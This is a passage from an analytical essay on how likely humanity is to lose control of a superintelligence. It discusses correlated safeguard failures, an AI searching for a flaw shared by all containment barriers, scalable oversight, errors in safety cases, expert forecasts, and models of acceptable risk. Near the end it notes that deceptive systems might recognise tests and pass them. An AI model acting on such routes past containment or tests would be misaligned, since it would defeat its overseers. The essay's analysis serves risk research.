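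Cappelen and colleagues are not hopeful about oversight, for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch. Small risks add up over a long period, and new AI abilities will sometimes outpace the methods for restraining them. The second reason depends heavily on their choice of a period of several thousand years. Small risks add up much less over 20 years, though a superintelligence might not need that long to defeat humanity.

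In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that its method may overestimate the danger by leaving out other ways to survive. For example, there might be many powerful, unfriendly AIs that prevent one another from taking over. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. Arguments that trace particular routes to disaster give a lower bound because they leave out other routes, and he recommends using both approaches.

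In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away. A host who does this rarely misses the main reasons. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because hosts have often seen friends miss parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation go through the arrival of superintelligence.

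Grossi (2025) raises a more serious problem in *What are the odds?*, which is that the protections are not independent. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment has failed, the only oversight left is the kind that doesn't need trustworthy AI. For someone who gave each protection a 50% chance of working, the chance that oversight works might then fall to 25%, which raises the risk of destruction from 6.25% to about 9.4%. A ban is also a crude form of oversight, and allowing for that overlap raises the risk to 10.4%.

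Grossi then adds a fifth protection to represent all the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If it has a 50% chance of working, it halves the original risk to about 3.1%. If it represents four separate ways, each with a 50% chance of working, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that no particular number, or even range, is justified. That seems right about the overall risk, but it gives little comfort to someone taking the bet, who would be relying on unknown ways of surviving a hostile superintelligence and could not prepare them.

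### When barriers fail together

Overlap of this kind can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several safeguards at once. In 2011 the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant left only one of 13 emergency diesel generators working. Another generator could take over if one broke down, but the same water reached nearly all of them or their electrical equipment.

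Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the chance of failure can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail at once 10% of the time, so having ten is no safer than having one.

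Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. Take four barriers that each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent,

P(all four fail) = 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or once in 10,000

Now add a common cause that has a 1% probability and defeats all four. When it is absent, the barriers fail independently as before:

P(all four fail) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101, or about once in 100

The common cause has made disaster a hundred times more likely. Someone who tested each barrier separately would hardly notice, because each one's failure rate has risen only from 10% to 10.9%. Adding a fifth barrier with the same weakness would lower the total chance of failure from 1.01% to 1.00%. Adding one that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to about 0.5%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour methods that fail in different circumstances, even if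 each is less reliable alone.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI behave well against seven conditions that might defeat them. The methods that developers can adopt most cheaply shared almost all their weaknesses, and six of the seven could fail if an AI drew the wrong general lesson from its training. Dung and Mai call the comparison exploratory, and it covers alignment methods rather than physical barriers, which could be more varied. But one company would probably choose all the barriers around its superintelligence, pay the people who run them and decide how much delay to tolerate. If that company were desperate to beat a rival, the pressure could weaken every barrier at once.

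An intelligent opponent makes common causes more dangerous because it can look for them, whereas a tsunami hits a power station regardless of where its generators are. Suppose there is a 20% chance that four barriers share a flaw, and that an accident would expose an existing flaw one time in 20. The probability that all four fail through that flaw is then 1%, the figure used above. An opponent that searched for such a flaw, and found it nine times out of ten when it existed, would raise the probability to 18% for the same barriers.

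A superintelligence would have a strong reason to search for a flaw that all the barriers share. Beating four independent barriers separately succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but finding one shared flaw would get it past all four. Failure rates from accidents are therefore a poor guide to failure rates against an opponent. Defenders can search for shared flaws too, and they start with better knowledge of their own barriers, but that advantage would probably not last against a superintelligence.

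### Ratings and the Compton constant

Another way to estimate the chance of failure is to treat containment as a contest and give each side a rating. The Elo formula behind chess ratings turns the gap between the two sides into a probability. In a contest without draws, if the weaker side is *d* points behind,

P(weaker side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A gap of 400 Elo points gives the weaker side a 1/11 chance of winning, or about 9%. The chance falls to about 1% at 800 points and about 0.1% at 1,200 points.

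For a superintelligence to fail 999 times in 1,000, the people and systems restraining it need a rating about 1,200 points above its own. In chess, that is the lead of a grandmaster rated 2500 over a casual player rated 1300. Such a lead is possible because the ratings measure skill at one particular contest. A prisoner can be much cleverer than the guards and still be held by a thick wall. But the lead would have to last as the AI improved. If the AI gained 400 points at escaping while the barriers stayed the same, its chance of success would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. Another 400 points would raise it to about 9%.

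*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure something similar, estimated that an AI system overseeing another rated 400 Elo points higher would succeed between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the task, and generally less often as the gap widened. The tasks were simplified, so these figures are not the odds for a real superintelligence. The Elo formula also needs a record of wins and losses, which doesn't exist for a superintelligence. Even if it did, a superintelligence that behaved well only while waiting for a better chance would have an artificially low rating.

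Engels and colleagues propose a name for the number that the whole subject is trying to find. They call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the American atomic bomb. If the same risk *p* comes round again at regular intervals of length *τ*, and one failure is permanent, then

P(still in control after time *t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*)

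If the annual risk of losing control stays constant, it can be expressed as a "half-life", the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%. The half-life is about 69 years at a risk of 1% a year, and about 693 years at 0.1%. In practice, the risk could fall as people learned from near misses, or rise as the AI improved.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose that a developer has dealt with all this and produced a safety case that puts the chance of defeat at one in a million. Should anyone believe that the chance is one in a million? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why not. The safety case gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. It cannot fully allow for argument error, the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound,

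P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A.

Say there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The total chance of failure is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so reducing the first would make little difference. If the developer improved the barriers until the estimate in the safety case fell to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 1,000.

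If the case for containment is wrong and the superintelligence is hostile, the chance of defeat is probably higher than 10%, because not much is left to stop it. If the chance of defeat in that situation is 90%, a 1% chance that the case is wrong gives a total risk of 0.9%. To get the total below 0.1%, the developer would need fewer than one in 900 arguments of this quality to have a serious flaw.

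People rarely reason that reliably. Ord and colleagues collect error rates from several fields:

- After allowing for differences in scrutiny between journals, a statistical model of medical publishing implied that between 0.1% and 1% of papers deserved retraction. Many flawed papers would not be bad enough to retract.
- In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong.
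- A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

These error rates come from other kinds of work, and most of the mistakes were harmless. A developer could also check its work far more carefully than a busy nurse can. But a safety case for a superintelligence would be long and novel, and would cover subjects that nobody understands well, so a 1% chance of a serious flaw seems, if anything, too low an estimate.

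Ord and colleagues sort errors into three types. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman. The underlying theory can also be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age, when nobody knew about radioactivity. For a superintelligence, the most obvious worry is the model, since a safety case can contain no false statements and still miss a way for the system to escape.

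The literature on AI risk also contains small errors. The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* says that if each of four protections has at most a 25% chance of working, the risk of destruction is at least 24%. The correct figure is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Grossi describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.375% as roughly a third, when it is a half. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on growth fail *or* the barriers fail, then join the same two events with *and* in the next sentence. Only *and* fits their definition of containment. These errors don't change the papers' conclusions, but they show that even careful people writing about probability make mistakes, which could matter more in a real fault tree. If two independent events each have a 10% chance, using an OR gate in place of an AND gate turns 1% into 19%.

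When a safety case gives a moderate estimate of the risk, such as 50%, an error in the argument could equally well mean that the true risk is lower or higher. But if the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can't be much lower and could be much higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate of 99.9%, and people who are nearly certain of doom should be less certain.

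Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause disaster. A hostile superintelligence is different, because there are well-understood reasons to expect harm if containment fails.

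Developers can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by producing a second, independent one. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But two safety cases from the same company could again fail for a common reason, such as both wrongly assuming that the company's tests reveal what the AI can do. Ord and colleagues also warn that people tend to reach the answer they want, and a company that has spent billions on a system badly wants to conclude that it is safe.

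### The Trinity test and the Large Hadron Collider

People have faced a calculation like this at least twice before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues calculated that this would not happen, and the first test, Trinity, went ahead in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In the usual version of the story, the physicist Arthur Compton had decided to continue only if the chance was below about three in a million. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000, which is ten times as high.

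The formula shows how fragile such a limit is. Suppose the calculation really did give three in a million, but there was a 1% chance that it had a serious flaw, and that even then the atmosphere would catch fire only once in 1,000 times. The total chance is then about 13 in a million, four times Compton's limit. The 1% may not be too pessimistic, since nine years after the Trinity test, scientists at the same laboratory got Castle Bravo's yield wrong by a factor of about two to four. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the atmospheric calculation in a 1946 report, after Trinity, and concluded that the air would not burn. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

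More than half a century later, critics feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth by triggering a collapse of the vacuum of space, producing "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself, or creating a black hole. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar or more violent collisions throughout the universe, and the Moon and stars have survived. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, one group calculated that the risk from strange matter was below two in a billion per year.

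That calculation had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the calculation was meant to establish. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years on the basis of this argument, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in it. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

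Physicists made a stronger safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments about black holes, each needed only if the one before it failed. First, any black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they did not, they should also keep their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

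Ord and colleagues praised this structure but wanted more work done before the collider ran. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no justification for assuming it was that low.

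Here they were probably too cautious. Even if a paper about black holes contains a mistake, most ways of being wrong about the physics would still leave the Earth intact, so a figure far below 0.15% seems reasonable. But they were right to distrust the extreme numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument had even a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and disaster then had a one in a billion chance of following, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. The collider has since run for many years without harm, but that would have been by far the most likely result even if the risk had been one in 1,000.

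There is less reason to trust a small risk estimate for a superintelligence than for the atomic test or the collider. Cosmic rays had caused collisions like the collider's for billions of years, but there is no natural record of superintelligences failing to escape. A superintelligence could also search for mistakes in the safety argument, which nitrogen and black holes cannot do. Most importantly, a mistake would be much more dangerous. The atomic test would probably have been safe even if the calculation about the atmosphere had been flawed, but a hostile superintelligence would probably defeat humanity if the argument for containing it were flawed.

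### What experts expect

Experts' overall judgement may be more reliable than such calculations. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest recent survey, questioning researchers in December 2024 and publishing the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio.hu, 2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A year earlier the median was 5%. The mean was 18.3%, and about a quarter of researchers said 25% or more.

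Some people inside the companies give similar figures over much shorter periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

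Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, have been less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for them and for experts on various global risks. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 1% chance. The experts saw a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the superforecasters saw a chance of about 2%.

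The two groups' past forecasts don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Nobody knows yet whether people who are good at forecasting a few years ahead are also good at forecasting catastrophes.

There are other reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. Answers also depended on wording. Respondents' answers implied a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For a question about when machines could take over every occupation, the equivalent date was 2098. If two such similar questions can produce answers 56 years apart,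 a differently worded question about catastrophe might easily have produced 3% or 30%.

Still, the forecasts imply a minimum chance that an AI's attempt to defeat humanity would succeed. Even if an AI were certain to try, a 2% chance of defeat would require the attempt to have at least a 2% chance of success, which is 20 times the 0.1% ceiling. Some of the catastrophes in these surveys would be caused by people misusing AI, which lowers the minimum somewhat. Even so, few of the researchers who gave 10% could consistently believe that a superintelligence would almost certainly lose.

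A low forecast of catastrophe is no evidence that containment works. Someone might reach 2% by giving a 50% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century, a 10% chance that it turns on people and a 40% chance that it then wins. This person is optimistic about AI but would still be foolish to rely on humanity winning, given a 40% chance of losing if a superintelligence turns on people.

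The spread between experts matters too. Suppose a government thinks it 90% likely that an optimist is right to put the risk at 0.01%, and 10% likely that a pessimist is right to put it at 10%. The government's own estimate should then be

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%

That is a hundred times the optimist's estimate, even though the government mostly agrees with the optimist. To get its own estimate below 0.1%, the government would have to be at least 99% sure the pessimist was wrong. It could reasonably discount some pessimists, since people who expect disaster are more likely to go into AI safety. But 99% is a lot of confidence to have in one side when well-informed people disagree this widely.

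### Are the numbers worth anything?

Many scientists dislike such estimates. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that predictions of doom lack the detail needed to test them. Multiplying guesses together and reporting the answer to a decimal place can make it look like a measurement. In the survival stories, the strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each of the four protections, so their final results differ by a factor of 6,561.

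Multiplying guesses also makes it easy to produce a small number. A developer could list ten barriers, each with a 50% chance of failing, and claim that all ten would fail together less than 0.1% of the time. Each additional barrier would halve the estimated risk, even if it only duplicated what the others already did.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to using them when people have to choose and doing nothing is one of the choices. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around one in 100,000 per flight, while some of its engineers said about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the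 programme's 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing that many would have been about one in a million. The engineers' rough guess was far more useful than the managers' precise-looking figure.

Khlaaf's criticism is a good reason to ignore the difference between an estimate of 10% and one of 15%. But it weakens the case for taking the bet at least as much as it weakens the pessimists' case, because anyone who takes the bet needs the risk to be very small and so is relying on a number, even if nobody writes it down. A person can refuse the bet while admitting to having no idea what the risk is.

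The formulas are probably most useful in reverse. A developer can start from the highest risk it would accept and work out what it would have to believe, instead of guessing every input and reporting the product. If that limit is 0.1%, and defeat is 90% likely if containment fails, the developer would have to believe that the chance of a shared flaw in all its barriers and the chance of a serious mistake in its safety case add up to less than about one in 900. Outsiders could then ask for the evidence behind each belief without first agreeing on a single probability of doom.

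## How much risk could the benefits justify?

A decision-maker's maximum acceptable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. Setting it at 0.1% is a choice, and someone who expected enough from superintelligence could set it higher. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave his own figure in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%.

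His reason was mainly curiosity. An AI clever enough to be terrifying could presumably also prove the Riemann hypothesis or find the quantum theory of gravity, and he wanted to know the answers. He also thought caution can do great harm. In his view, the activists who held back nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s caused the world to burn far more fossil fuel.

Aaronson's 2 percent limit would allow an average of 160 million deaths, out of eight billion people, in exchange for knowledge. People have since gained some of that knowledge without taking the risk. In November 2026, as Mother Jones reported, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, which is not a superintelligence. The benefits to weigh against the risk are therefore only those that a superintelligence would add to what weaker AI can provide.

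Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. A person with a Faust parameter of 2% who believes the real risk is 10% should refuse. Aaronson did estimate the danger in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in March 2023. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2% as well. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding with extreme caution.

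The maximum acceptable risk follows from how good or bad each outcome is. Let S be the value of success, D the value of defeat and N the value of not taking the bet. Going ahead with a probability *p* of defeat is better on average if

(1 − *p*)S + *p*D > N

which means that

*p* < (S − N) / (S − D)

If success is worth +1, defeat −20 and declining the bet 0, the benefits could justify at most a 1/21 chance of defeat, or about 4.8%. Those values are arbitrary, and economists and philosophers have tried to find better ones.

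### Wealth against survival

An economist at Stanford, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes and then stop. While the AI runs, people get richer, but every year it might kill everyone. The model has these parts:

- *T* is the number of years the AI runs.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person while it runs.
- *δ* is the yearly chance that it causes human extinction.
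- *c*₀ is consumption per person today, and *c* is consumption after *T* years, so *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*).
- *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing, or "utility", that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption.

The chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*δT*), so society should choose *T* to make e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible. Running the AI a little longer adds utility at the rate *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), and puts utility at risk at the rate *δ* × *u*(*c*). Society should stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the level of consumption *c*\* at which to stop:

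*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and estimates yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is currently about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to live for and less use for extra money.

Suppose the AI brings 10% growth a year, five times the usual American rate, at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Society would run the AI for 40 years, consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction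 would be 33%. At a risk aversion of 2, society would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. At 3, the total risk would be about 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. That is below 6, so society should stop at once, even with log utility. The recommendation changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration, but the difficulty they show is real. With log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never switch it on if the risk is 2%, and nobody can estimate the danger of a superintelligence precisely enough to tell which is right.

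In the model, the acceptable risk also depends on how rich a person is. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse anything above about 0.8%. The people who run AI companies are much richer than that, so on this model their own interests should make them unusually cautious, unless they expect to gain far more than everyone else.

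### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's model, at a risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The average American therefore has a yearly utility of 6, and utility approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. However rich a superintelligence made the average American, it could raise their yearly utility by no more than a sixth.

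A second model adds the possibility that AI also lengthens lives. In it, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and mortality either stays the same or halves.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the mortality |
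|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking. At a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, partly because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same benefit. Halving mortality would justify a 25% risk even if nobody got any richer, because it would raise the value of the future by a third at the discount rate Jones uses. A second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, while more wealth adds little once people are rich. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change people's chance of being alive.

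The case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medicine. A superintelligence that made everyone a billionaire but did not extend their lives would justify only a small risk.

### Where the 97% comes from

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument from longer lives much further than Jones does. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and thinks a better one is risky surgery for someone who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

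His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

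(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. The condition becomes

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The threshold is much lower if medicine improves less. If a superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%, according to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

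According to Bostrom, the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%. He clarified this after many readers took the figure as a risk he was willing to run, and he added that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He had also written in the paper that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Betting that a superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity offers less to gain than these models assume. Success in Bostrom's model means an aligned superintelligence that works wholeheartedly on human health. The bet would also succeed if the system were hostile but securely contained. Its operators would then have to limit its contact with the world and distrust every drug it designed, since a treatment taken by billions of people would be an obvious way to harm them. If these precautions limited medical progress to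 adding one year to the average person's remaining 40, the highest justifiable risk would be 1 − 40/41, or 2.4%. Operators could get more out of the system by trusting it more, but that would weaken the containment.

The tolerable risk also depends on how bad defeat would be. Bostrom's formula counts defeat as immediate death, with a value of zero. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But people could also survive in conditions worse than death. If defeat had a value of minus 1,400 good years, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 49%.

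Discounting has a similar effect. People often care less about benefits far in the future, and economists represent this by valuing each year a fixed percentage less than the year before. At 3% a year, most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing, and the same comparison between launching now and never launching gives a threshold of 44%.

### Launch now or later?

Now and never are not the only options. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom therefore adds a starting risk *p*₀ that falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. The chance that a launch after *t* years ends in catastrophe is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more expected years of life through greater safety than it loses through ordinary deaths. Setting the two equal gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and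 launch:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, *p*\* is about 19%. The table combines thresholds from this formula with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
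|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, so the model's best option is to launch early despite a very high risk. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough.

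The model overstates the harm of waiting by assuming that 2.5% of the people now alive die every year (*m*₀ = 1/40). The current 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the population. The average of 40 remaining years is realistic, but most of the deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the launch threshold at 10% yearly progress from 19% to about 6%. The threshold would rise slowly as today's population aged, but a world that faced a 20% risk would still wait several years instead of eight months.

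Some other adjustments raise the amount of risk the benefits could justify, and others lower it. The next table adds three of them one after another, with safety research removing 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of years of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years also lose 3% of their value a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
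| Life after success is also twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future favours waiting at first, because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favour launching earlier, because impatient people want to reach the good years soon.

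The risk aversion in the last row is mild. Bostrom takes a value of 0.26 from studies of how people value years of life. A person with that value would refuse a coin toss between dying at once and doubling their remaining years, but would accept it if winning multiplied those years by slightly more than two and a half, for example from 40 to about 102. Many people would refuse that bet too. Researchers also have little evidence about how people value lifespans of several centuries.

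The acceptable risk also depends on how long a person expects to live. If safety research removes 10% of the risk a year, then by the formula someone who expects to live five more years should launch at a risk of 65%, and someone who expects 60 more years should wait until it has fallen to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have the least to lose and the least time left. It would favour a later launch on the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

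### A pause just before launch

Bostrom advises developers to go "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. This is because safety research probably doesn't advance at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system exists, when they can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then slower and slower progress as the easier problems run out. A month of delay therefore improves safety most just after the system is ready. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of them, it is also worth reaching that stage sooner so that the more productive research can begin.

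Tests add another reason to pause. In a further version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of 80% fails a test 80% of the time. A single pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. Developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

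The policy's weak point is its assumption that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. If they recognise the tests and pass as often as safe systems do, a pass should leave the estimate at 50%. A developer who followed the policy anyway would launch a dangerous system early if it was good enough at deception to pass.

The pause is also safe only if the system can be contained. In Bostrom's model, studying the finished system carries no risk because the catastrophe can happen only at launch. But if a hostile superintelligence had a 1% chance of escaping from the laboratory each month, a one-year pause would carry about an 11% risk of escape, which could cancel much of the benefit of the research. Bostrom partly allows for this by suggesting that developers increase the system's abilities slowly and pause before they scale it up fully. Pausing at that earlier point would be much safer, although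 researchers would be studying a weaker system than the one they meant to launch.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its own head start to pause, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up.

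### Objections to counting only the living

In his calculations, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by how it affects particular people, in this case those who already exist. Critics have objected most to his leaving out future generations, who count only in so far as living people care about them.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it especially strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to persuade many people that the far future matters enormously. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He suggests that an ordinary person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this guess, but it is plausible. Many people have no wish to live for centuries, and many want their children to grow up, their culture to last and humanity to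 continue after they are gone. Häggström separately objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions asking people for their consent.

The paper does consider people's love for each other, and concludes that its effects roughly cancel out. Old people might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and young people an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. This argument works for preferences about timing, but not for the wish that humanity continue, because almost nobody wishes for it to end.

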